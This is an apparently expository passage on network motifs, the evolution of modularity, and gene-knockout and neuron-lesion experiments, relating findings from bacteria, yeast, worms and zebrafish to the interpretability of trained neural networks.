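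In their model, as in the classic account, the all-activating loop never responds faster on average to a sudden change in the signal than the same gene with a constant amount of Y. But how tightly the proteins bind determines how long the delay is and whether it affects switching on or switching off. Over a substantial part of the range of binding strengths, loops with AND logic delay only switching on, as expected. Elsewhere they cause no appreciable delay in either direction, and at some extreme values they delay only switching off. Loops with OR logic cause little delay when X and Y bind about equally tightly, which Yang and colleagues consider a realistic case.

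The simple formula explains one of these failures. If Y binds very tightly, its threshold K is a tiny fraction of its steady level, so Y reaches K almost at once. A loop that delays only switching off is harder to explain with an on-off model. It could arise if X binds so tightly that the little active X left after the signal changes is enough to occupy the DNA. Z would then stop only when Y had decayed.

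The loop's effect also depends on how fast the signal changes. Yang and colleagues simulated a loop in which either activator is enough but only one can bind at a time. When the signal changed suddenly, the loop delayed switching off and hardly affected switching on. When the signal changed slowly compared with the loss of protein, the loop still delayed switching off, but it also sped up switching on by a similar amount. Y has time to keep up with a slow signal, so Z follows the steady level for the current signal, and its path up is the reverse of its path down.

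The incoherent loop has similar limits. In the model, it produces pulses only if X binds tightly, and it makes the response much faster only within a restricted range of binding strengths. If Y binds weakly, the loop barely speeds up the response, which agrees with the simple formula for F close to 1.

These calculations don't contradict the experiments on living bacteria, which measured the behaviour directly. The extreme binding strengths may also be rare in real cells. But given the calculations, it is unsafe to assume that the rest of the 138 loops in the *E. coli* map act as delays or accelerators just because a few well-studied ones do.

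When the strengths of a circuit's links are unknown, modelers can look for a property that holds for nearly all strengths. Prill, Iglesias and Levchenko (2005), in *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization*, did this for stability. For every three-node and four-node pattern, they calculated the probability, across possible signs and strengths of its links, that the circuit returns smoothly to its steady state after a small disturbance. Patterns without feedback always do, so their probability is 1. A single feedback loop between two nodes lowers it to about 0.4, and more complicated feedback lowers it below 0.2.

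Feedback can greatly change how nodes respond to a disturbance. Suppose two nodes lose activity at rates of 0.3 and 0.7 and also act on each other. They settle smoothly only if the product of the two link strengths is between −0.04 and 0.21. Below that range they oscillate as they return, and above it the disturbance grows.

Prill and colleagues compared these scores with motif abundance in five biological networks, including those of *E. coli*, yeast and the worm. Among patterns with the same number of links, the stable ones were generally more over-represented. They proposed that a need for stability helps shape networks. The correlation is real, but the score mostly reflects whether a pattern contains feedback. A network may lack feedback for other reasons, such as a general flow from sensors to effectors. The score also can't distinguish between patterns without feedback. The bi-fan and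 the bi-parallel both score 1, so stability can't explain why only the bi-fan is a motif in *E. coli* while both are motifs in the worm.

### Loops that share parts

The equations for the feed-forward loop describe a single loop of three nodes, but most real loops share nodes with others. In *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles*, Gorochowski, Grierson and di Bernardo (2018) examined ten biological, social and engineered networks. In every one, the loops shared more nodes than in randomised networks with the same number of loops. Gorochowski and colleagues then sorted pairs of overlapping loops into 12 types by which nodes the loops share and what role each shared node plays.

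In 80–90% of the loop pairs in the transcription networks of *E. coli* and yeast, the two loops share either X alone or both X and Y. As an example of sharing both, the yeast regulators Gln3 and Dal80 together control 17 output genes.

An analysis of one loop at a time remains mostly valid despite this kind of sharing. The equations take the activity of X as given, and Z does not affect X or Y, so adding another output does not change the existing ones. Sharing can also add a function. If each output gene has a different threshold for Y, each has a different delay, so one pair of regulators can switch on a group of genes in a fixed order.

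In real cells, this is slightly more complicated because each binding site takes up some of the regulator. An *E. coli* cell has only about ten copies of its lactose operon repressor, and Mangan and colleagues note that even a few extra copies of the lactose promoter can measurably weaken repression. They judged that this would not affect their experiment, because a cell has more than 100 copies of GalS.

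The overlaps are more of an obstacle in the worm's nervous system, where 58% of the pairs belong to two types in which one neuron receives input from all or most of the others. If a neuron has four inputs, the combined effect of any two depends on the other two. X and Y may both be necessary when the other inputs are silent, but either may be enough when the others are active. A researcher then can't assign AND or OR logic to a single loop without specifying the state of its neighbours. Attribution graphs are likely to have the same problem, because many features contribute to each later feature.

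### Testing a loop in a trained network

The delay in a cell depends on one route being slower than the other. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* (Glass, Jin and Riedel-Kruse, 2021) shows that a chain of regulatory steps behaves approximately like a single step with a built-in delay, and that the delays along the chain add up. By this reasoning, a feed-forward loop amounts to two arrows from X to Z, one fast and one slow. With AND logic, Z switches on only if X is active now and was active some time ago.

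Nothing builds up or decays between layers in a single pass of a language model, so the pass has no counterpart to "some time ago". The delay account therefore does not apply as it stands to a loop such as the one from Dallas to Austin. The stability score also cannot distinguish patterns within a pass, because none of them has feedback and so they all score 1.

Other arrangements could have a real counterpart to the delay. In a recurrent network whose units keep a fixed fraction of their activity from one step to the next, Y would build up along the same kind of curve as a protein, and the derivation would need little change. In a transformer, an attention head could carry X from the previous word into Y. If Z required both Y and the current X, it would respond only when X was present at two words in a row. To show that a trained model does this, researchers would have to find such a loop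 and vary how long X lasts.

Functions that don't depend on timing carry over more easily to artificial networks. *The incoherent feed-forward loop can generate non-monotonic input functions for genes* (2008) describes how the loop's output can rise and then fall as the input gets stronger. This happens if a moderate input activates Z and a stronger one also activates enough of the repressor Y to reduce Z. Two artificial neurons can do the same. Let y = max(0, x − 1) and z = max(0, x − 2y). As x increases from 0 to 2, z rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1, then falls back to 0. The loop therefore lets z detect intermediate values of x without any delay.

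In a coherent loop within one pass, the logic matters most when Y has inputs other than X. If Y depends only on X, then Z is just a function of X, and the loop can only change the shape of that function. In the Dallas example, other words in a prompt might also activate the Texas features. The logic would then determine whether the model needs both Dallas and Texas to answer "Austin", or whether either is enough.

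The arrows of an attribution graph, even with their strengths, don't show whether a unit needs both of its inputs or just one. Suppose z = max(0, x + y − b), where x and y are each 0 or 1. If b is 1.5, z is active only when both inputs are, but if b is 0.5, either input is enough. On a prompt where both inputs are active, each contributes 1 to the sum whichever value b has, so the arrows look identical.

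Finding the logic would take at least four runs of the model: one with X and Y intact, one without X, one without Y, and one without either. In the run without X, the researcher has to hold Y at its original value, because removing X would otherwise weaken Y too. Deleting the binding site in the galactose experiment worked the same way, cutting one link and leaving the others in place. The researcher should record how active Z is in each run, not just whether it is on. Unlike a gene's production rate, the output of a neuron of the kind above has no maximum, so a second input can increase it even when the first is enough to activate the neuron.

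The next step would be to measure signs and strengths by gradually increasing X and recording Z twice, once with Y free to respond and once with Y held fixed. The difference between the two curves is the effect of the route through Y, which may reinforce the direct effect, oppose it, or do one at low values of X and the other at high values. If the route makes no difference within the range that X covers on ordinary text, the loop has no function there, even if it appears in the graph.

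Ingram and colleagues' practical objection is that the necessary measurements are hard to obtain. This is much less of a problem in trained networks, where researchers can read and change every value. The harder problem is that the loop's logic may vary from prompt to prompt. In the example above, a third feature that adds 1 to z has the same effect as lowering b from 1.5 to 0.5, so it turns a gate that needs both X and Y into one that needs only X or Y. A researcher would therefore have to repeat the measurements on many prompts, with Z's other inputs at different levels, before assigning the loop a general function.

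## Simulated evolution of motifs and modules

Nobody recorded what selection favoured while the *E. coli* network was evolving. In a simulation, researchers choose what to select for, and they can rerun the simulation without that selection to see which patterns arise anyway. Most such studies use genetic algorithms, which start with a population of random networks, then score the networks on a task and breed from the best in each of many generations.

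### Goals that share sub-problems

Kashtan and Alon (2005) used this method to investigate why living things have separable parts. They evolved circuits of simple logic gates to compute a fixed function, such as (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. An engineer would build a part for each XOR and join the two with an AND gate. The evolved circuits gave the right answers, but their wiring was tangled and had no such parts.

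Kashtan and Alon then changed the goal every 20 generations, for instance by switching the AND to an OR and back. Both versions need the same two XORs. Under these "modularly varying goals", the circuits evolved a separate part for each sub-problem and a small part that combined the results. After a switch, only the connections between parts had to be rewired. The motifs in the circuits also visibly matched pieces of the goal. Wentworth's essay *Evolution of Modularity*, which summarises a chapter of Alon's textbook, adds that these circuits reached a given level of performance much faster than circuits evolved under a constant goal. When the goal changes completely at random, the circuits fail to adapt.

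They reported the same effect in tiny neural networks with a "retina" of eight pixels. When the goal alternated between detecting patterns on both sides of the retina and detecting a pattern on either side, the networks developed a module for each side.

Modularity is the degree to which a network splits into groups that are densely connected inside and sparsely connected to each other. For any proposed split, the standard measure is

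Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ],

summed over the groups. L is the number of connections in the network, l the number inside the group, and d the total number of connection ends at the group's nodes. The first term is the share of connections that fall inside the group, and the second is the share one would expect if the ends were joined at random. Take two triangles joined by a single connection. L is 7, and each triangle has l = 3 and d = 7, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. If all six nodes count as one group, Q is zero.

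A program searches for the split with the highest Q. Such a search finds a fairly good split even in a random network, so Kashtan and Alon rescaled the result:

Q_m = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand).

Q_rand is the average for randomised networks, and Q_max is the highest possible value for a network with the same degrees. A score near zero therefore means that the network is no more modular than expected by chance.

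The goals also have to keep changing. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) recall in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* that when the goal stays constant, even a modular network rapidly evolves connections that make it fitter but less modular.

In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations. A network whose output is a·x₁ + b·x₂ illustrates one way it can work. If the only goal is to return 1 for the input (1, 1), any weights with a + b = 1 will do, and nearly all of these solutions mix the two inputs. A second goal, returning 1 for the input (1, −1), requires a − b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfies both goals, which gives a separated solution where the output depends on the first input alone.

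The result also depends on how mutations change the connections. According to *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modular goals lead to modular networks if each mutation multiplies a connection's strength by a random number, but not if it adds a random number to the strength. Multiplication barely changes a connection already close to zero, so weak connections stay weak. Multiplication is also the better model of biological mutation, according to the paper.

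### Whether function determines motifs

Burda, Krzywicki and colleagues (2011), in *Motifs emerge from function in model gene regulatory networks*, sampled gene networks from among all those that perform a given function instead of simulating evolution, so that the result would not depend on the quirks of a design algorithm. Each network had 16 genes, and the strength of each link depended on how well a 12-letter string representing a binding site matched the string for a transcription factor. Millions of random networks included none that worked, so the program started from a random network, mutated it until it worked, and then moved from one working network to the next by further small mutations.

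Burda and colleagues counted patterns only among essential links, those a network needs to function. Networks that had to hold two, three or four steady states contained on average 0.7, 2.4 and 3.0 toggle switches respectively (pairs of genes that repress each other and activate themselves). Randomised versions with the same degrees averaged about 0.002. Networks that had to run through a repeating cycle of eight steps had no toggle switches, but averaged about 11 four-gene feedback loops, 11 bi-parallels and two bi-fans. These patterns were almost absent from the randomised versions and entirely absent from the steady-state networks.

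In this model, a network's function determines its motifs, and the effect is very large. But the feed-forward loop was not a prominent motif for either function. Networks with the same function could also be wired in many different ways. Among those with four steady states, the most common wiring accounted for less than 1% of the networks.

*Evolution enhances mutational robustness and suppresses the emergence of a new phenotype* (2020) provides further support, finding almost the same motif counts in evolved networks and randomly sampled networks of high fitness. However, the function need not be as specific as Alon's group supposed. *Motif statistics of artificially evolved and biological networks* (2014) describes networks selected only for settling into a steady state or alternating between two states. Their motif profiles closely resembled those of real gene networks, with many feed-forward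 loops and few feedback loops. A profile like that of *E. coli* is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured a function as specific as noise filtering.

Knabe, Nehaniv and Schilstra (2008), in *Do Motifs Reflect Evolved Function?*, found little connection between motifs and function. They evolved one group of gene networks to respond to a periodic signal with a periodic output, as a biological clock does, and a second group to produce two behaviours, depending on an extra signal. As a baseline, they put a third group through the same mutations and recombination without selection. In an earlier conference paper, *The Essential Motif that wasn't there*, they argue that this baseline is better than shuffling the links of a finished network, because it includes the effects of mutation.

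Motif counts differed more within each evolved group than between the two groups. Individual networks had over-represented motifs, but cutting a link in the most significant motif did no more harm than cutting a random link. The paper's supplemental information describes tiny average differences with huge standard deviations for this comparison, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because their methods differed. Burda's group compared very different tasks, whereas both sets of networks in Knabe's study had to produce rhythmic output. Burda's group also discarded links the networks didn't need to function, while Knabe's group counted all links. Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues (2019), in *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology*, point out that Burda's group concentrated on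 networks that performed well and Knabe's did not. This difference matters because a network that never mastered its task can't show what a solution looks like.

### Evolving a filter for brief signals

Xiong and colleagues tested the standard explanation of the coherent feed-forward loop. Their simulated cells, with most parameters taken from yeast, had to make a protein in response to a lasting signal and ignore a ten-minute one. The model included random fluctuations in gene expression, and gene duplication and deletion, which can produce motifs as by-products. The protein's gene needed two bound activators, so AND logic could evolve if the two had to be different.

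When the signal could act directly on that gene, feed-forward loops with AND logic often evolved in the 25 runs that reached high fitness, but not in the less successful runs. They were much rarer in control runs without selection, without brief signals, or with harmless brief signals. Xiong and colleagues then broke the AND logic by adding a binding site. The cells responded slightly better to lasting signals but much worse to brief ones, so their overall fitness fell.

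This is better evidence for the filter explanation than any motif count, because the controls hold mutation constant and vary only the selection. It shows that selection for filtering can produce the loop, but not that the loops in *E. coli* arose this way.

Other circuits can do the same job. In another 238 runs, the signal had to act through intermediate transcription factors. Of the 30 fittest runs, 18 evolved a feed-forward loop with AND logic and 26 evolved a bi-parallel with AND logic, sometimes with both patterns among the same genes. In the bi-parallel, the signal activates two transcription factors, and the cell makes the final protein only when both are present. One factor builds up and decays quickly and the other slowly, which gives the circuit a fast route and a slow route. Both routes have the same number of steps, so a wiring diagram without these rates would not reveal the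 filter.

The bi-parallel evolved even more often when there were no brief external signals. Random bursts of gene expression inside the cell can resemble a signal, but the bi-parallel reacts only if both intermediate factors happen to appear at the same time. Feed-forward loops rarely evolved under these conditions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that these loops delay the response more than such short bursts require, or that an accidental burst of one factor can switch on the other.

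The simulation also illustrates why maps contain meaningless links. By chance, a transcription factor had about one weak binding site in each gene's control region. When Xiong and colleagues ignored these weak sites, most feed-forward loops without AND logic disappeared, while loops with AND logic remained.

### A cost on connections

Another proposed cause of modularity, besides varying goals, is a penalty on connections. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) gave networks much the same retina task as Kashtan and Alon but kept the goal fixed. Networks selected for performance alone evolved tangled wiring. When selection also penalised connections, they evolved separate modules for left and right. The networks evolved with the penalty also adapted faster than the others when the goal was later switched once, from "both sides" to "either side".

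A penalty on connections favours modules here because connections between the left and right halves contribute little to the task, so removing them does the least harm. Clune and colleagues suggest that the two explanations may work in sequence. Modules speed up adaptation, but selection can't favour them for that reason until some exist, and the penalty could produce the first ones as a by-product. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that the same penalty also leads to hierarchy, which did not evolve without it even when the task was hierarchical.

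The connection cost is easy to identify in a brain, where a longer nerve fibre takes more space and energy. It is harder to identify in a gene network, which has no wires, and Clune and colleagues list this as an open problem. One possible answer comes from Burda's model, in which few DNA sequences bind a given transcription factor strongly, so mutations tend to weaken strong links. The networks in that model evolved to be sparse without any explicit penalty on links.

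Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, propose a cause of modularity that requires neither a penalty nor a fluctuating environment. A skin cell and a liver cell have the same genes but use them differently. Groups of genes that can change independently help evolution add a new pattern of gene activity while keeping an old one.

The varying-goals account also requires natural environments in which the sub-problems stay the same while their combination changes. Wentworth had seen no quantitative evidence of this but considered the examples in Alon's book suggestive. Bacteria need to follow different chemicals in different places, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. The ribosome, which builds proteins, has by contrast had nearly the same task throughout evolution, and most of its pieces have no obvious separate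 function.

Parter and colleagues tested the idea on bacterial metabolism. According to Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, they found that metabolic networks tend to be more modular in species from changing environments. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* later questioned this link. Even a firm correlation would not establish the cause, since bacteria from varied habitats differ in other ways too, and it would not show that the habitats share sub-problems.

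Changing targets are not enough on their own to make modularity evolve. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated hosts and parasites kept forcing gene networks to alternate between targets. Modularity did not increase under any of the parameters tested, even when only half of the genes had to change.

### Attempts to get modules in artificial networks

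In 2022 a team at the AI Safety Camp, a programme for volunteer research projects, tried to reproduce the retina experiment with Wentworth as mentor. Their networks did not become modular under either constant or varying goals, whatever mutation rate, population size or selection method they tried. The team used a simpler method of choosing parents than Kashtan and Alon did, and did not repeat the logic-circuit experiment. But they reasoned that if varying goals are a general cause of modularity, these differences shouldn't matter.

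They suggested that repeated switching between the same two goals selects for whatever network handles that one switch best, which may be a tangled network in which a few lucky changes turn one answer into the other. A modular network would have the advantage only when the next goal is new, so they proposed drawing goals from a large set and never repeating one. They also hadn't ruled out that their algorithm was unable to find the modular solutions.

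The team also doubted the measure. Q treats a network as a graph, but two strong connections can cancel each other and transmit nothing, so two groups can have a high density of weights between them without exchanging information.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, applied a connection cost to ordinary training by gradient descent. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, assigns every neuron a position in space and minimises

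prediction error + λ Σ d × |w|,

where w is a connection's weight, d its length and λ the strength of the penalty. (There is a similar charge on biases, the constants added to each neuron's input.) Every so often the program also swaps two neurons in the same layer if this shortens the connections. A swap doesn't alter what the network computes, but it changes which connections the penalty will weaken next.

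One network had to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. It split into two unconnected parts, one for each formula. Modularity reduced performance only modestly on some tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. The error on two other sets of formulas rose about eightfold and elevenfold but remained small.

Modules that look separate may still depend on each other. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 developed three parallel modules, which Liu and colleagues compare to voters in a majority vote. But disabling one module reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. If each module could compute the answer alone, the other two should have kept accuracy high. The result fits better with each module supplying part of the evidence. The number of modules also varied with the random starting weights.

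In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether such training helps a program find circuits. He trained a small digit classifier in five ways and searched each version for neurons that detect closed circles (as in 8 but not 3) or straight lines. The search copied neuron activity from one image's run into another's and kept the neurons that changed the output most. "Distance" below is the gap between the circuit's output and the full network's, with 95% confidence intervals.

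| Training | Distance, circles | Distance, lines | Search time in seconds (circles, lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 95.4, 86.5 |
| Penalty on weights | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 94.3, 86.1 |
| Penalty and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 94.8, 86.9 |
| Penalty scaled by length | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 94.3, 86.5 |
| Full method | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 93.8, 84.5 |

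Nainani concludes that the full method significantly improves circuit discovery. But the plain penalty on weights, which ignores position, accounts for 86% of the improvement on circles and 99% on lines, and the search was only about 2% faster. The distances are also not adjusted for the size of each network's outputs. Penalised networks have smaller weights and probably smaller outputs, which would reduce the distance even if the circuit were no better. The experiment therefore supports sparse training more than modular training, and only in one small network. (Researchers have since trained language models with sparse weights.)

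### When to expect separable parts

Ordinary training already produces some modularity. Nainani cites Filan and colleagues' finding that trained networks divide into clusters more readily than randomly initialised ones. Salatiello's (2026) review, *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that training on several tasks at once promotes modules in image classifiers and recurrent networks, and suggests that the varying-goals effect may explain this. The two-weight example above shows why the goals need not alternate, since training that network on both inputs together gives the same separated solution.

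A varied task is not enough, however, once a network has hidden layers. Suppose a linear network with two hidden units has to copy two inputs to two outputs. The modular solution sends each input through its own hidden unit, with four weights of 1 and four of 0. Another solution works equally well with eight weights of size 0.71 (1/√2). It puts the scaled sum of the inputs in one hidden unit and their scaled difference in the other, then recovers the original inputs from these. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, is 4 for both solutions, so it favors neither. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, like the one in brain-inspired modular training, is 4 for the modular solution and about 5.7 for the mixed one.

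Neurons that turn negative values into zero can't mix signals this freely, so they may favour separation somewhat. The residual stream of a transformer has no such restriction, because layers add to it. Another reason for caution is that basic gradient descent adds a correction to each weight rather than multiplying it, and in the mutation study additive changes did not produce modules even for modular goals.

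A language model's training text requires the same abilities in many different combinations. This is closer to the never-repeated goals that the AI Safety Camp team proposed than to two alternating goals. So we should expect a model to have steps that it can recombine, but not necessarily groups of neurons with few connections between them. The Dallas experiment fits this, because the step from a state to its capital still worked when the researchers swapped in California, which the prompt had not mentioned. They found that step by looking for features, and a search for clusters in the wiring might have missed it.

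## Gene deletions and neuron lesions

When Mangan and colleagues cut a link in the galactose loop, they already had equations for the loop and a prediction to test. More often, biologists remove a part they know little about and try to infer what it does from what goes wrong. Geneticists do this with knockouts, which remove or disable one gene, and neuroscientists do it with lesions, which destroy or silence a neuron or brain area.

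A knockout can show that a gene is necessary. If a yeast strain grows well on the sugar galactose but poorly when the gene *GAL1* is deleted, the strain needs *GAL1* for normal growth on galactose. The result doesn't show that *GAL1* is sufficient, because growth depends on many other genes. It also doesn't show what the gene does. *GAL1* and *GAL7* encode enzymes that process galactose, *GAL2* encodes the protein that carries it into the cell, and *GAL3* encodes the sensor that detects it. Deleting any of them slows growth on galactose, so a researcher who measures only growth can't tell which of these roles the deleted gene has.

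### Killing neurons in the worm

Lesions of single neurons have been particularly informative in *C. elegans*, because every worm has the same neurons and anatomists have mapped their connections. In 1985 Chalfie and colleagues worked out how the worm escapes from a gentle touch. They used the wiring map to list the neurons that could carry the signal, killed chosen cells in young worms with a laser, and checked whether the worms still moved away when touched. Their circuit contains six touch-sensing neurons, five pairs of interneurons (which pass signals between other neurons) and 69 motor neurons.

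The review *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans* describes what the six touch neurons do. Three of them make the worm back away from a touch near the head, and two make it move forward from a touch near the tail. The sixth, PVM, responds to touch near the tail, but worms without it still escape, and it can't trigger an escape by itself. Someone who had only recorded from PVM would probably have concluded that it was part of the reflex.

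The wiring map alone would also have been misleading, because the touch neurons connect to many cells that probably play no part in escape. Chalfie and colleagues used the map to identify candidate interneurons, then killed them to find out which ones the reflex depended on. They found that the signal from the head takes two routes and the signal from the tail takes one. Studying a single reflex also helped, because it uses only part of the nervous system.

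A lesion without an effect is harder to interpret. Rabinowitch and Schafer (2008) point out that worms can sometimes compensate for losing a neuron early in development, for example by reorganising the remaining neurons. A neuron can therefore take part in a behaviour even if worms that grow up without it behave normally. The neurons needed for a behaviour also vary between species. In *C. elegans*, three sets of neurons contribute to the response to a light touch on the nose, but a related worm needs only one of them.

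### A strain for every yeast gene

Giaever, Chu and colleagues, in *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome* (2002), extended the knockout to nearly a whole genome. They deleted 5,916 yeast genes, one per strain, and replaced each with an otherwise standard piece of DNA containing two 20-letter sequences unique to that strain. These sequences work as barcodes, so all the strains that survived the deletion could compete in one flask. They grew the mixture, took samples and measured how much of each barcode remained. A strain that grows at 90% of the normal rate completes 13.5 generations while the others complete 15, so its share of the mixture falls to about 35% of its starting value (2^−1.5).

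In a rich medium containing glucose, 1,105 of the genes (18.7%) were essential, and biologists had known of only about half of these. Giaever and colleagues then tested the other strains under six more demanding conditions. They found 62 strains unusually sensitive to salt, 47 of them new, although two earlier searches had covered the whole genome. They also found ten genes not previously known to be needed for normal growth on galactose, one of the best-studied processes in yeast.

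Those ten genes show that the effect of deleting a gene can be a poor guide to what the gene does. One of them, *YKL037W*, may have nothing to do with galactose, since deleting it probably damages the start of a neighbouring gene that the cell does need. Three others, *FTR1*, *FET3* and *ATX1*, belong to the system that brings iron into the cell. Yeast relies more on respiration when it grows on galactose, so it may need more iron.

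The collection also has systematic gaps. The salt test could not detect the cell's main sodium pumps because their genes are nearly identical and the automated procedure could not target them individually. *From sequence to function* notes that all the strains descend from one laboratory strain, S288c, and a gene that is essential in S288c may be dispensable in another yeast.

Giaever and colleagues also compared the genes a cell needs in a medium with the genes it switches on there. Of the genes whose RNA increased significantly in galactose, fewer than 7% were necessary for normal growth on it. In concentrated sorbitol, a sugar alcohol, the figure was 0.34%. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that stressed cells may switch on many genes even though only a few help. Some of the other genes may have backups that hide the effect of deleting them. In either case, a gene's activity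 was a poor guide to whether the cell needed it, which is a reason not to assume that the most active features in a trained network are the ones its performance depends on.

### Genes that seem dispensable

About 80% of yeast deletions have no obvious effect in rich medium, partly because the medium supplies every amino acid and the cell doesn't need the genes for making them. Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008) ran 1,144 tests on the deletion strains with different chemicals and environmental stresses, and 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one test.

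A result like this needs a strict statistical threshold. If each test had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false positive, a deletion with no effect would have about a 68% chance of appearing harmful at least once in 1,144 independent tests. A measurable effect can also be tiny. Still, it is hard to dispute that most of the genes that look useless in rich medium do something the cell doesn't need there.

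Other genes look dispensable because a second gene can do the same job. To find such pairs, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues built more than 23 million yeast strains with two mutations each (*A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, 2016). Yeast can't live without its essential genes, so for these they mostly used mutants whose protein works normally at low temperatures but poorly at higher ones, and tested them at a temperature where the cells grew slowly.

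Two mutations show a genetic interaction, or epistasis, if their combined effect differs from what one would expect from their separate effects. Let f_A and f_B be the growth of the two single mutants, as a fraction of normal growth, and f_AB the growth of the double mutant. If the mutations act independently, each should reduce growth by the same proportion whether or not the other is present, so the expected value is f_A × f_B. The interaction is the difference:

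ε = f_AB − f_A × f_B

| f_A | f_B | Expected f_AB | Observed f_AB | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | No interaction |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.30 | −0.42 | Negative interaction |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.80 | +0.08 | Positive interaction |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | Synthetic lethality |

In the last row, deleting either gene alone appears harmless, but deleting both kills the cell. This can happen when the two genes provide alternative ways of making something the cell needs. A positive interaction can arise when both genes belong to the same pathway. If losing B has already shut the pathway down, losing A as well does no further harm.

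The expected value is a null model, and the choice of model matters, as it did for motif counts. Suppose two mutants grow at 0.4 and 0.5 of the normal rate and the double mutant grows at 0.1. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected rate of 0.2, so the interaction is negative. Subtracting both losses (0.6 and 0.5) from 1 instead gives −0.1, which means death, so the same double mutant grows faster than expected, and the interaction is positive.

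Costanzo and colleagues found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. Negative interactions tended to connect genes with related functions. Positive ones were less informative and often reflected general effects on cell division or on how the cell handles its proteins. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as nonessential genes.

Brain regions can also back each other up. In primates, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, can each trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, reports that animals recover after permanently losing either one but have a lasting deficit after losing both.

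Testing genes in pairs still misses any gene that has two backups. Yeast has roughly 6,000 genes, so testing every set of three would require about 36 billion strains, far too many to build. Because genes can back each other up, a cell that survives losing any one of several genes may still die if it loses them all, which makes it harder to construct a minimal genome.

### Mutants that adjust to the loss

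A backup gene may already be active before the deletion. Compensation occurs when other parts of the system change in response to the loss and hide its effect. Biologists noticed compensation when two ways of disabling the same gene gave different results. A mutation disables a gene permanently, whereas a knockdown temporarily reduces the protein made from it. In zebrafish, researchers often knock down genes with morpholinos, short synthetic molecules that bind to a gene's RNA and keep the cell from using it properly.

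Rossi and colleagues (2015) studied *egfl7*, a gene active in the lining of blood vessels, in fish. According to *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure*, knockdown of the gene caused severe vessel defects, but mutating it caused no obvious ones. Genes for Emilins, proteins found, like Egfl7, in the material around cells, were more active in the mutants but not in the knockdown fish. The extra Emilins could explain why the mutants had no obvious vessel defects.

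The other possibility is that the morpholino is toxic or binds to the wrong RNA. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, note that researchers had attributed many such discrepancies to off-target effects. One way to check is to inject the morpholino into mutants that lack the intended gene and have adjusted to its loss. They should tolerate it if it acts only by blocking that gene, but it should harm them if it does harm through some other target. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* reports this test for another zebrafish gene. The injected mutants grew significantly longer vessels than injected fish with at least one working copy, which suggests that much of the morpholino's effect was specific.

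El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, found how some mutants compensate for a damaged gene. Many mutations introduce a premature stop signal into the gene's RNA copy, or messenger RNA (mRNA). Cells break down these faulty copies, and for several zebrafish and mouse genes this breakdown increased the activity of related genes. Mutants that made no RNA from the damaged gene did not compensate and had more severe defects.

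Two knockouts that eliminate the same protein can therefore have different effects, depending on how the researcher broke the gene. A mutation that leaves faulty RNA behind may trigger a response that deleting the whole gene, including its promoter, does not. Yeast researchers partly avoid this problem because each strain in the deletion collection lacks a gene's coding sequence, though other forms of compensation remain possible.

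Compensation can also be present in older fish and absent in younger ones, according to *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a review of zebrafish studies. Because some established mutant lines compensate, *Genetic compensation in a stable slc25a46 mutant zebrafish* argues for studying the first generation of fish after gene editing instead.

### Sudden silencing and permanent loss

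Experiments on rats and songbirds show that a quick, temporary disruption can also mislead, even though it gives the system less time to adjust.

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart. They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the part of the motor cortex that controls the paw the rats mainly used. The rats' movements became disorganised and their success rate fell sharply. Yet in an earlier study, rats that had permanently lost their motor cortex performed the task normally 5–10 days after the lesion, without further practice. Those lesions affected far more tissue than the drug did.

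Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the team discovered the discrepancy by chance. The lead researcher accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area completely to see whether the effect would be the same.

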